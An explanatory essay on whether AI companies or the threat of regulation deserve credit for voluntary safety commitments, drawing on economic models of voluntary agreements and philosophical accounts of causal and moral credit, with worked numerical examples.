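# Voluntary AI safeguards and the threat of regulation: who deserves the credit?

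## Why the word "voluntary" leaves the question of credit open

Voluntary AI safeguards are safety measures that AI companies adopt without being legally required to. On 21 July 2023, President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to announce a set of them. According to the White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised to test their systems before release, in part with independent experts. No US statute required such tests. Congress was holding hearings on AI that summer, and the same fact sheet said the administration was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation.

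The fact sheet credits both sides, stating that the administration had "secured" the commitments and that the companies had "chosen to undertake" them. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story published by PBS, uses "brokered", which falls somewhere between the two.

The company reading of such a promise is that the company would have adopted the measure without any threat of regulation. The threat reading is that, without that threat, the company would have adopted the measure later, in a weaker form or not at all. There may also be a common cause, such as an accident or public alarm, that produces both the safeguard and the threat, so that they appear together although neither caused the other.

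The record of that July contains some evidence for each reading. The companies signed the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and so accepted its commercial reason for testing, which is that red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, is "essential for building successful products". Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), records him describing a six-month study with biosecurity experts of how AI could help people misuse biology, and saying that Anthropic had already put mitigations into its models. That work must have begun around January 2023, months before the White House summoned any chief executives. This is decent evidence for the company reading, but Amodei was describing his own company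 to people who could legislate against it, and regulation was already a threat in January 2023, since the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021.

The timing supports the view that the threat of regulation prompted the commitments. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records that the July hearing followed one in May with Sam Altman of OpenAI, so the companies made their promise between the two hearings. The signatories also said they meant the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as a "bridge to government action". It is less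 clear how seriously the companies took the threat. Their lawyers could judge a bill's chances as well as Senator Josh Hawley, who complained at the July hearing that in his time in the Senate there had been much talk about the big technology companies and no movement on legislation.

Public fear of AI could be a common cause of both the threat of regulation and the voluntary safeguards, since it leads voters to push senators towards a bill and customers to push companies towards reassurance. Senator Blumenthal opened the same hearing by saying that the word he kept hearing from the public about AI was "scary", and the July text lists public confidence among the reasons to test.

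All three explanations predict that companies would make the same promises at the White House. A company that already runs tests gives up little by promising them. One that fears a licensing regime promises tests hoping to look as if it needs no licence, and one whose customers are worried promises tests to calm them. The explanation may even vary within one firm, which might have studied bioweapons risk on its own initiative but agreed to watermark images because officials asked.

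Signing a commitment is also weaker evidence than carrying it out. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that voluntary measures carry no penalties, so a company can sign and change nothing. They scored the 16 eventual signatories on 30 indicators of publicly disclosed conduct. A good score shows that a company published evidence of the conduct, but not what caused it. Wang and colleagues want future commitments to require companies to clarify whether signing changed what they did. That would still isolate only the effect of signing, which is narrower than the effect of the threat of regulation, because a company might have tested out of fear of Congress whether or not it signed.

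### Terms

Anticipatory compliance means that a company adopts a measure before any law requires it, because it expects a law. The definition includes the cause, so applying the term to the 2023 promises assumes that the threat of regulation led to them.

A regulatory threat combines the chance that a government adopts a binding rule with the burden that rule would place on the company. A remote chance of compulsory licensing, which was on Blumenthal's list, may worry a developer more than a near-certain duty to publish a document. Companies respond to the perceived threat, meaning the threat as their decision-makers judged it at the time, and they can overestimate or underestimate it.

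Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, a study of internet regulation, instead defines a threat of regulation as anything that officials with regulatory power say or do, in public or in private, to convey that they want a company to behave differently. A threat in this sense can occur when regulation is unlikely, as when a senator without the votes to pass a bill threatens a company. Regulation can also be likely without such a threat, as when a bill nears passage but no official has said anything to the companies it covers. Álvarez Ugarte also sorts threats by how public and how formal they are, and observes that private, informal ones are the hardest for researchers to see. A chronology that relies on hearings and bills will miss private telephone calls, and so will tend to understate the pressure on companies.

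The shadow of hierarchy is the influence that a government's credible ability to legislate or intervene has on private self-regulation. The phrase comes from political science, where "hierarchy" means passing laws and issuing executive decisions. Héritier and Lehmkuhl, in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, stress that a firm's response depends on how likely it thinks legislators are to act, and on how they would do so. A firm can be influenced without a warning if it knows that the government could step in should self-regulation fail.

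A voluntary agreement, such as the one of July 2023, is a commitment without legal force that government and companies settle between them. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A developer can write a framework alone, but voluntary agreements have also covered them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies pledged to develop and publish frameworks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53*.

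Codification means writing an existing company practice into law. The main American example is California's SB 53, a 2025 statute that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it argued that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many of its competitors already followed. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes this as the usual path of a safety standard, with aviation as a precedent. Single companies write policies, governments gather them into joint promises, the workable parts become industry practice, and a legislature makes them binding if too few companies follow. The fact that company practice came before the law supports crediting the companies less than it appears to, because a company that expects a law will also act before it passes.

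### Two meanings of "preemption"

Writers on this subject use "preemption" for two unrelated things. One is forestalling, in which a company acts voluntarily so that a law does not pass, or passes in a weaker form. Héritier and Sandra Eckert's *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* uses the word this way when it describes what follows "once legislation has been pre-empted" by industry self-regulation. The other is federal preemption, in which federal law displaces US state law, and the result may be more regulation or less. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers in several areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors proposed in November to turn that clause into "floor preemption", under which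 state laws more protective than the federal one survive.

A company can publish a safety framework to make a state bill seem less urgent while also lobbying Congress to override state AI laws altogether.

It was unclear from the start whether voluntary action would forestall laws. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, wondered in 2023 whether the White House commitments would prove "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". Blumenthal treated them as a building block. He told his subcommittee that the promises showed the goals could be achieved without stifling innovation. That is an argument for a statute, so a company that makes commitments to head off a law can strengthen the case for one.

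### Who can threaten

In the United States, most attention to regulatory threats goes to Congress, but agencies can also make them, sometimes with powers they already hold. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, can pursue a company that publishes a safety promise and breaks it. An agency can also apply pressure without making an explicit threat. Álvarez Ugarte recounts how the chairman of the US broadcasting regulator urged television networks in the 1970s to keep the early evening suitable for children. The broadcasters quickly complied, though the chairman later testified that he had only been sharing some thoughts.

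Courts put pressure on developers through the threat of liability. Wildeford explains that when judges decide whether a company was negligent, they often look at what similar companies do. A safeguard that most developers adopt by choice can therefore become the standard for judging a developer that didn't adopt it, and the pressure on the remaining developers grows with each company that does. Legislators can add to this pressure by making it easier to sue, as Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in a bill a few weeks before the July 2023 hearing.

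The threat of regulation also comes from American states. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that on 19 December Anthropic had set out how it would comply. By then a binding rule was almost certain, so this case is very different from a promise made while a bill is still in committee. Other states may follow. A Utah legislator who withdrew a similar proposal in 2026 plans to bring it back, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

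Finally, foreign jurisdictions can bind companies that want to sell there. The European Union's AI Act is mandatory, and a developer that must run a test for Europe may find it simplest to run the same test for every market.

If one of these sources withdraws its threat, the others may remain. The federal government withdrew much of its threat in 2025, but California's law and Europe's law stayed in place. The administration did turn against state AI laws, but through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes. So a safeguard that outlived the federal retreat does not by itself show that the company deserves the credit. The threats also don't simply add up. Héritier and Lehmkuhl report that a threat loses credibility when parts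 of a government disagree about whether to legislate, and the federal and California governments have disagreed a good deal.

### What depends on the answer

If the threat of regulation produces safeguards, a government that withdraws the threat gives up some safety, even if it repeals nothing and no company announces a change. If companies would adopt the same safeguards anyway, a law that copies their practice may add little except paperwork, and a government that drops a bill in exchange for a promise of those safeguards has made a poor trade.

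Even if companies deserve the credit for adopting a safeguard, the law may deserve credit for maintaining it. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it claimed the practices behind the bill as its own and its competitors' work, but also warned that without the law companies could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety programmes in order to compete. Amodei had told the Senate two years earlier that private action was not enough. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, since a law that binds its rivals to what it already does would require little change from it, but the argument may still be right.

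The advice would change again if public alarm caused both the safeguards and the threat of regulation. The safeguards would then survive the withdrawal of a bill for as long as the alarm lasted. They would be at risk when it faded, which is also when legislators lose interest.

### The period in dates

The AI record begins in 2019, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in stages. The White House commitments followed in July 2023 and the Seoul pledge in May 2024, and the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The threat of US federal regulation receded from January 2025, although in July the Senate refused to suspend state AI laws. California enacted SB 53 that September. In September 2026 the White House and six technology companies signed a new voluntary accord, and in November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. At the start of December 2026 the United States still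 had no comprehensive federal AI law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any such law uncertain under divided government. Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

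## Formal models of companies acting under a threatened law

In the 1990s, economists who studied pollution built mathematical models of the threat reading. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator and a polluter who try to agree on a voluntary target, knowing that a legislature may impose a law if they fail. The company accepts a target that costs C(q) if this is no more than the expected cost of the law, p × C(L), where p is the probability of the law and C(L) is what it would cost the company.

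The most a company would pay to avoid the law therefore depends only on the law's probability multiplied by the cost of complying with it. In a hypothetical case, a company would pay up to $10 million to avoid a 10% chance of a rule costing $100 million, and the same amount to avoid a 50% chance of a rule costing $20 million. The regulator also has a limit, because accepting a very weak voluntary target may be worse than trying to pass the law. Where the two sides settle between these limits depends on their bargaining power.

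Segerson and Miceli found that, with a single company, some voluntary agreement always leaves both sides better off. The agreed target is generally higher when the law is more likely to pass. If the law is likely enough, the target may, but need not, reach the level that is best for society. When the law is uncertain, a company would agree to that level only if acting voluntarily cost less than complying with the law, or if the law would have required more. Segerson and Miceli think acting voluntarily can cost less because it gives the company more freedom in how to meet the target.

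In this model, companies act only because of the threat of a law, even though the legislature never passes one. Counting statutes would therefore miss the government's influence.

### Early action, a bargain and a law

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) takes as given the probability that the law will pass. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010), the company can influence that probability. Fleckinger and Glachant write about pollution, but they say that the quantity the company chooses could be any measure of performance, so it can represent safeguards here. Their model is a game with three stages.

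1. The company adopts an amount of safeguards r on its own. It cannot go back on them later.
2. The company and the regulator bargain over a target q. If they agree, the company meets the target and the regulator seeks no law.
3. If they do not agree, the regulator asks the legislature for a law that requires q*, the level that is best for society. The law passes with probability p. If it fails, the company stays at r.

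The regulator influences p by working for the law: gathering evidence, say, or answering the objection that the law would ruin the industry. Reaching a probability p costs the regulator γ(p), and each further increase costs more than the last. Write U(q) for social welfare when safeguards are at level q, with the company's own costs already counted. The regulator, whom Fleckinger and Glachant assume to be benevolent, keeps working until a little more effort costs exactly what it gains:

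γ′(p) = U(q*) − U(r)

The left side is the cost of a small further rise in p. The right side is what society gains if the law passes instead of failing. Raising r makes society better off even if the law fails, so the right side shrinks and the regulator stops at a lower p. This happens even though nobody in the legislature has changed their mind, because the regulator has less to gain from the law and may have other bills to work on.

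A safety framework that a developer publishes unprompted resembles r, and the White House commitments of July 2023 resemble q. The commitments fit q imperfectly, because the regulator in the model gives up the law in exchange for the agreement, whereas the Biden administration still meant to pursue legislation.

### A worked example

This example uses invented functions and figures, not Fleckinger and Glachant's. Let U(q) = 2q − q², which reaches its maximum of 1 at q* = 1. Let the company's cost be C(q) = q² and the regulator's be γ(p) = p², so γ′(p) = 2p.

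Suppose first that the company does nothing early, so r = 0. Then 2p = 1 and p = 0.50. If bargaining fails, the company expects a cost of 0.50 × 1 = 0.50, so it will accept any target up to 0.71, which costs about the same. The regulator expects a gain of 0.50 × 1 = 0.50 from attempting a law and spends 0.25 on the attempt, for a net gain of 0.25. It therefore prefers any target above 0.13 to attempting a law.

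If the company adopts r = 0.2 before the bargaining, society already has U(0.2) = 0.36, so 2p = 0.64 and p falls to 0.32. The company's expected cost without an agreement is 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 0.04, or about 0.35, and it will accept no r above 0.59. The regulator now expects 0.46 and will accept no r below 0.27.

Early action has lowered the most that the regulator can extract and raised the least that the company can get away with. Whether the company gains depends on which end of the range it would have landed at. Fleckinger and Glachant assume that the two sides settle on the target that maximises the product of their gains, with each gain weighted by that side's bargaining power. On that rule the example gives these targets:

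| Regulator's bargaining power (0 = none, 1 = all) | Target if r = 0 | Target if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

The company wants the lowest target it can get. Against a weak regulator, acting early only loses it the lenient deal it would otherwise have struck. The step to 0.2 starts to benefit the company when the regulator's power passes about 0.52, which gives the regulator the stronger position. A very small early step helps from 0.375. Fleckinger and Glachant prove that some such threshold exists for any functions whose curves have the shapes they assume.

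A company that does nothing before it signs a voluntary agreement may still be responding to the threat of regulation. It may have judged that the officials were weak negotiators and waited for them to offer lenient terms.

### When forestalling helps society

If the regulator cannot make voluntary agreements, stage 2 disappears and the company always acts early. In the example, the company does best by choosing r = 0.36, which cuts the chance of a law, p, from 0.50 to 0.21. Expected welfare, net of the regulator's costs, still rises from 0.25 to 0.63. The regulator would have been better off than before even if it had kept p at 0.50, because the early safeguards remain if the law fails. Since it chooses 0.21 instead, that must leave it even better off.

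When stage 2 is restored and the regulator has all the bargaining power, the company again chooses r = 0.36, for the same reason as before. This time its early safeguards lower the negotiated target from 0.71 to 0.55, and social welfare falls from 0.91 to 0.80.

Voluntary agreements can still benefit governments. In the example, a regulator with all the power gets 0.80 with an agreement and 0.63 without one. A regulator with no power gets 0.25 with an agreement, because the company then does nothing early. This regulator would do better to commit to not negotiating. Fleckinger and Glachant show more generally that a ban on agreements helps when the regulator is weak and hurts when it is strong.

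In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2003, Lyon and Maxwell (2000) had reached a more favourable result with a different order of moves. Companies may first adopt a clean technology on their own. The regulator then decides whether to propose a pollution tax, which is less likely to pass the more it would cost the industry. The regulator offers a voluntary programme, with a subsidy for those who join, only if there is no tax. In this model, early action that forestalls the tax always raises welfare, because the regulator drops the tax only when it prefers the outcome with the early measures to the expected outcome of proposing the tax to the legislature.

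Fleckinger and Glachant attribute the opposite results to the order of moves and the kind of agreement. In their game, the company bargains while the law is still a threat, so it can act early to weaken the regulator's bargaining position. In Lyon and Maxwell's game, the agreement comes after the law has failed and gives companies a handout, which they have no reason to prevent.

Lyon and Maxwell chose the order of events in their model with American climate policy in mind. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax, which industry lobbying defeated, and later that year it introduced a plan based on subsidies and voluntary programmes. Lyon and Maxwell interviewed officials at the Environmental Protection Agency, none of whom named regulatory threats as important to the creation of such programmes. All said that the agency typically used voluntary programmes where it had no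 legal authority to do more. Many other scholars disagree. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018), a literature review, cites several who hold that voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong threat.

If the White House obtained the 2023 commitments because Congress might act, they fit Fleckinger and Glachant's model. If it obtained them because Congress would not act, as Senator Hawley's complaint about years of talk suggests, they look more like the fallback in Lyon and Maxwell's model, and the companies may have signed for modest benefits such as good publicity. A voluntary agreement is therefore poor evidence of a strong threat.

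In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the industry takes early action only if it can stop the tax proposal altogether, never merely to soften the tax. When proposing a tax is very costly for the regulator, a little early action is enough. As that cost falls and the threat grows stronger, the industry must do more, until the cost of stopping the tax exceeds the benefit and early action drops abruptly to nothing. A company that does little while a serious bill advances may therefore have concluded that the bill will pass regardless of what the company does.

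In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model a threat of regulation that comes from the public rather than from a regulator. Consumers have to spend time and money to get involved in politics, and companies can keep them out by doing enough voluntarily that getting involved no longer seems worthwhile. Under certain conditions everybody gains, because nobody then has to spend anything on influencing policy. The paper also tests the idea on releases of toxic chemicals. The mechanism suits AI fairly well, because it only requires that the public could be roused to act, even if no regulator has a plan.

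### Lobbying and broken promises

The regulator in these models is benevolent, but companies can also lobby the legislature. In one version of Fleckinger and Glachant's game, the company and the regulator both spend money to persuade legislators, and the probability of the law (p) equals the regulator's share of total spending. Early action (r) still lowers p, which falls from 0.50 at r = 0 to 0.40 at r = 0.2 with the example's functions.

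Their conclusions depend on what the regulator can influence. If it can change only how strict the law is, and not whether it passes, early action does not change welfare. A company does nothing early if it expects to negotiate. Otherwise, it does just enough to make the regulator indifferent to having a law. Legislative fights over AI are about what a law says as well as whether it passes, so the main result may hold only partly.

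Another weakness is that the company in Fleckinger and Glachant's model always keeps its word. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, had reached a tidy result on a similar footing. With a green lobby and a polluters' lobby competing to sway the legislature, an agreement always emerges and is more efficient than the law. A year later Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, dropped the assumption that the agreement binds. If the company breaks its promise, all the regulator can do is go back to the legislature, and that takes time. The company keeps a promise of cost C(B) only if

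C(B) ≤ δ × [C(L) + x(L)]

where C(L) is the cost of complying with the eventual law, x(L) is what the company would spend on campaign contributions to weaken it, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the company gives to costs that fall later. If the law and the contributions would together cost 100 and the company values later costs at 60% of present ones, it will honour promises that cost up to 60. It may still sign a more demanding one, with no intention of honouring it, to delay the law.

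The effect on welfare is now ambiguous. A legislature that yields easily to lobbyists writes weak laws, which makes a voluntary agreement more attractive by comparison. But the threat of a weak law also does less to deter the company from breaking the agreement. Glachant finds that agreements produce higher welfare than the law when the legislature resists lobbying and the company is patient, and also when the legislature gives in and the company is impatient.

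Impatience is a real concern with AI developers. A company that believes the next two years will decide who leads its market will give little weight to a law that might bind it in the third year. Under Glachant's condition, it would sign readily but keep only the promises that are easy to keep.

### More than one company

If one company's early safeguards make a law less likely, its rivals benefit without sharing the expense. Segerson and Miceli found that this incentive to free-ride can make a voluntary agreement less likely. When Fleckinger and Glachant extend their game to several identical companies and leave out the bargaining stage, each company takes less early action than it would if they acted together, and each does less as the number of companies grows.

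When there is bargaining, a strong regulator and a rule that every company must sign, all the companies but one adopt early exactly what the agreement will later require. The last does less, and its reluctance sets the target for everyone. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) finds a similar "toughest firm principle", in which the company with the most aggressive attitude towards control essentially determines the outcome. A joint promise by seven AI companies may therefore mostly reflect the least willing of the seven. The others might have been ready to promise more, and their readiness could have come from the threat or from their own convictions.

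### Promises in an AI race

The companies in the models so far are polluting factories. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models AI developers racing for a large prize. At every step, a developer works either safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which costs nothing and is faster by a factor s. Unsafe work can end in a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. Developers tend to copy whichever developers are doing well, whereas the polluters calculate their best strategy.

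The outcome depends on the risk of disaster. With s = 1.5, the value used in most of the paper's simulations, developers work safely of their own accord if the risk is above about 0.78. If it is below about 0.33, taking risks is better for everyone in the model, and developers do so. The difficult zone is between those figures, where safe work would be better for all of them but they work unsafely because they are racing each other.

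Punishing all unsafe work helps in the difficult zone but can suppress useful risk-taking where the danger is low, and early in a technology's development nobody knows which zone they are in. Han and colleagues therefore model pairs of developers who can commit to working safely. A developer that commits and then cheats is slowed down, either by its partner, who is also set back by punishing it, or by an outside institution. A developer that declines to commit may take risks without punishment, but partners who wanted a commitment will then work unsafely too. In the simulations, this arrangement reduces unsafe work in the difficult zone and has little effect in the low-risk zone. When punishment is inefficient, developers that commit and then cheat can survive.

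This model has no legislature. Developers make promises because of what other developers will do, which gives the case for crediting companies a mechanism that doesn't rely on goodwill. But the good results require sanctions, and the White House commitments carried none. In the version with an outside institution, which Han and colleagues suggest could be the European Union or the United Nations, a public authority does play a role, but only by punishing broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive practices is perhaps the nearest American equivalent. If a company kept a promise under that power, it would be hard to credit the company alone.

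### The missing baseline and the falling threat

The pollution models that compare early action with bargaining measure a company's effort from zero. Fleckinger and Glachant define zero as the point at which the company has already made every improvement that pays for itself in the market. Lyon and Maxwell leave out customers who would pay more for a cleaner product, and technologies that cut both pollution and costs. This is a reasonable way to isolate the politics, but it leaves out what the company would have done without the threat, and the case for crediting the company depends on that. Suppose a developer's safeguards come to 0.5 on some scale. If it would have had 0.4 of them anyway, the threat explains only the remaining 0.1, but the models provide no way to work out that split. If red-teaming is as good for business as the White House signatories agreed, it is part of the conduct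 these models leave out.

The baseline also affects how likely a law is. A regulator deciding how hard to push for a law considers how much it would improve matters and has no reason to consider companies' motives. A developer that tests its models purely to please customers reduces the gain from a law as much as one that tests to prevent the law. Both make a law less likely, so if a bill loses support after companies adopt safeguards, that doesn't prove they adopted them to stop it.

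The condition that fixes p creates a second difficulty for anyone looking for the threat in the historical record. In the worked example, the company acted because it faced a 0.50 chance of a law if it did nothing, and acting lowered that chance to 0.32. A researcher who measured the threat afterwards would find 0.32, or no bill at all if the two sides had reached an agreement. Across a number of industries, the strongest safeguards could therefore coincide with the weakest remaining threats even if threats had produced all the safeguards, and a simple correlation would wrongly support the company reading.

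The 0.50 is the chance of a law if the company does nothing. The company has to guess at this chance before it acts, and afterward nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't acted. The best substitute is an estimate of the perceived threat from before the safeguard appeared, and preferably from before the company let anyone know it was coming.

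## What credit means, and which observations would separate the readings

The pollution economists treat credit as causal, asking whether a company would have made the same effort if nobody had threatened a law. People who praise an AI company for a safeguard often mean something else as well, such as that it acted for good reasons (moral credit) or worked out how to do something new (inventive credit). Causal, moral and inventive credit for one safeguard can go to different actors.

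### One policy, several claims to credit

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 19 September 2023, and a 2025 edition calls it a "first-of-its-kind public commitment". But when Anthropic announced the policy, it thanked ARC Evals, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, for "originating and spearheading" the framework behind it. A week later ARC Evals, since renamed METR, published its own account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content and design. Going by publication dates would therefore credit Anthropic with METR's idea. The US government also has a small claim to credit, because Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on federal biosafety standards for handling dangerous biological materials.

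We can't infer why a company adopted the policy from who invented it. METR says it designed such policies as a first step that safety-concerned developers could take themselves, not for policymakers or as a substitute for regulation. (It reworded that passage in October, after some readers worried that it was offering a substitute.) A company could still adopt METR's design to impress legislators.

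Moral credit depends on why people acted. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, separates whether an action is right from how much praise the person deserves for it. Her example is Kant's grocer, who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty brings in profit. The grocer does the right thing but earns no particular praise. Singh, in *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, adds that the grocer would earn none even if self-interest made him extremely reliable about being honest.

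A developer that tests its models because it fears a licensing law is acting from self-interest, like the grocer, and so is one that tests because red-teaming is good for its products. The company reading could therefore be entirely correct even if the company deserves no moral credit.

Executives can also deserve moral credit for a safeguard that would not exist without the threat of regulation. Some may sincerely fear AI-assisted bioweapons but be unable to spend months on testing while their rivals skip it. If a law that would bind everyone becomes likely, they can act on their convictions.

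Philosophers disagree about what reasons a person must act on to deserve credit. Arpaly thinks it is enough to respond to whatever makes the action right, even without thinking of it as right. On her reading, Huckleberry Finn deserves praise for helping Jim escape slavery because he has come to see Jim as a person, even though he believes he is doing wrong. Singh objects, using the example of a surgeon who saves a snakebite victim only because saving lives interests him. Singh thinks the surgeon deserves no credit for doing the right thing, because he doesn't care whether it is right. AI developers probably employ some people like the surgeon, who test for dangerous capabilities because they find the problem absorbing.

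If a second developer copied Anthropic's policy because a state bill was about to require one, the legislators would get the causal credit, and Christiano and METR would get the inventive credit. The moral credit might go to an engineer who built the tests very carefully because she feared a pandemic, even if the company would have hired someone else had she refused.

### When neither is enough, and when either would do

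The usual test for causal credit is to imagine an actor absent and consider what would not have happened. Lawyers call this the but-for test. It works well when an outcome has one important cause, but badly when it has two.

Sometimes a safeguard requires both a willing company and a threat of regulation, a situation called joint necessity. For example, a developer's safety team may want to run bioweapons tests that the board will fund only if a law looks likely. The but-for test gives both the team and the threat credit for the whole safeguard, because the tests wouldn't happen without either one. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) illustrates the problem with two donors who each give $1,000 to a project that costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. Nothing happens if either donor withdraws, so each gets credit for all 15 units, and the credits add up to 30.

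In overdetermination, either customer demand or the threat of regulation would have been enough on its own to make the developer run the tests. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses a standard legal example in which two campers each fail to put out a fire. The fires merge and destroy a lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone. Each camper can truthfully say that the lodge would have burned anyway, so neither counts as a cause under the but-for test. Applied to the developer, the same test gives no credit to either the company or the threat of regulation.

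Choosing between the company reading and the threat reading doesn't settle who contributed more, because both readings concern what happens when the threat is absent. Under joint necessity, the safeguard required both the threat and the company's willingness, so the threat reading is correct even though the willingness made just as much difference. The company reading is correct under overdetermination, where either would have been enough, even though an unwilling company would have adopted the same safeguard.

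Some legal scholars prefer to ask whether a factor is a necessary part of some set of factors that would have been sufficient to produce the outcome. Each campfire meets this test, and so do the company and the threat in both structures. Ferey and Dehez point out that the test gives little information about how much each cause contributed.

### Splitting the credit with numbers

To measure how much credit each contributor gets, they use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. If the contributors arrived one at a time, each would get credit for whatever it added to the result. The order is arbitrary, so the method averages each contributor's credit over all possible orders.

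In an invented example, a developer's safeguards score 60 points. Without the threat of regulation, the developer would have reached its baseline of 30. A company that cared only about the expected law would have reached 10. With neither the willingness nor the threat, the score would be 0.

- If the company's willingness arrives first, it brings 30 points, and the threat then adds 30.
- If the threat arrives first, it brings 10 points, and the company's willingness then adds 50.

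The company's average is (30 + 50) / 2 = 40, and the threat's is (30 + 10) / 2 = 20. These add up to the actual total of 60 points. Under the but-for test, the company would have received 50 and the threat 30, for a total of 80, which is 20 points too many.

With v standing for the score that each combination produces, the company's share is

½ × [v(company) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(threat)]

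The same calculation handles joint necessity and overdetermination:

| Case | Company alone | Threat alone | Both | But-for credit (company, threat) | Shapley credit (company, threat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint necessity | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60, 60 | 30, 30 |
| Overdetermination | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0, 0 | 30, 30 |
| The example above | 30 | 10 | 60 | 50, 30 | 40, 20 |
| The same with a more effective threat | 30 | 40 | 60 | 20, 30 | 25, 35 |

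Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole result, equal contributors get equal shares, a contributor that never changes the result gets nothing, and a contributor's shares in two separate results add up to its share in the combined result. The last condition is convenient for studying AI companies, because a researcher can score bioweapons testing and watermarking separately and then add the credits.

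The method needs figures that nobody has. Ferey and Dehez say that in their legal cases every value except the actual outcome is hypothetical, and they set the value with no actors to zero by convention. In the AI example, only the 60 can be observed. The last two rows of the table differ only in the score with the threat alone, which is unobserved, yet that difference moves most of the credit from the company to the threat. Because threats come and go, the record may contain some evidence about the score with the company alone. It is harder to find a threatened company with no willingness of its own, and the nearest substitute is probably the most reluctant company facing the same threat.

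The answer also depends on how one counts the contributors. Sempere counts ten government bodies instead of one in an imaginary Indian vaccination programme and gets different shares. If the threat in the joint-necessity case came from Congress, California and the European Union, and the safeguard needed all three, four contributors would split the 60 points equally. The company's share would fall from 30 to 15 even though its conduct was the same.

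Assigning credit also assumes that either the company's willingness or the threat of regulation could be removed without changing the other. That is doubtful here, because early safeguards can make a law less likely, and public alarm may drive both the willingness and the threat.

A government that is thinking of dropping a bill needs the but-for figure for the threat. The Shapley value, which is better suited to assigning praise, would be the wrong guide even with perfect figures. It gives the threat 30 points under both joint necessity and overdetermination, but dropping the bill would remove 60 points of safeguards under joint necessity and none under overdetermination.

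Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* offers a measure that does distinguish the two structures. An actor's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other facts one must change before the outcome depends on that actor. Under joint necessity, N is 0, so the company and the threat each score 1. Under overdetermination, N is 1 because one must first remove the other cause, so each scores ½. The scores do not add up to a fixed total.

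Their measure also depends on which cause actually produced the outcome. In one of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Suzy's degree of responsibility is ½ and Billy's is 0. A developer that publishes a framework in March purely for its own reasons, when a law would have forced it to do so in September, is in Suzy's position. With real companies, it is difficult to establish that the September law played no part in the decision to publish in March.

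### Why causal credit does not require motives

Moral credit in particular is hard to settle, because outsiders cannot know what a board was thinking. Executives have good reason to present fear of a law as conviction, and they may not know their own motives.

Causal credit depends on what the company would have done under a weaker threat. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of their definition of responsibility. A doctor whose drug kills a patient is a cause of the death even if he didn't know the drug was dangerous. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) describes a similar separation in a leading restatement of American tort law, which apportions damages first by causation and then by responsibility.

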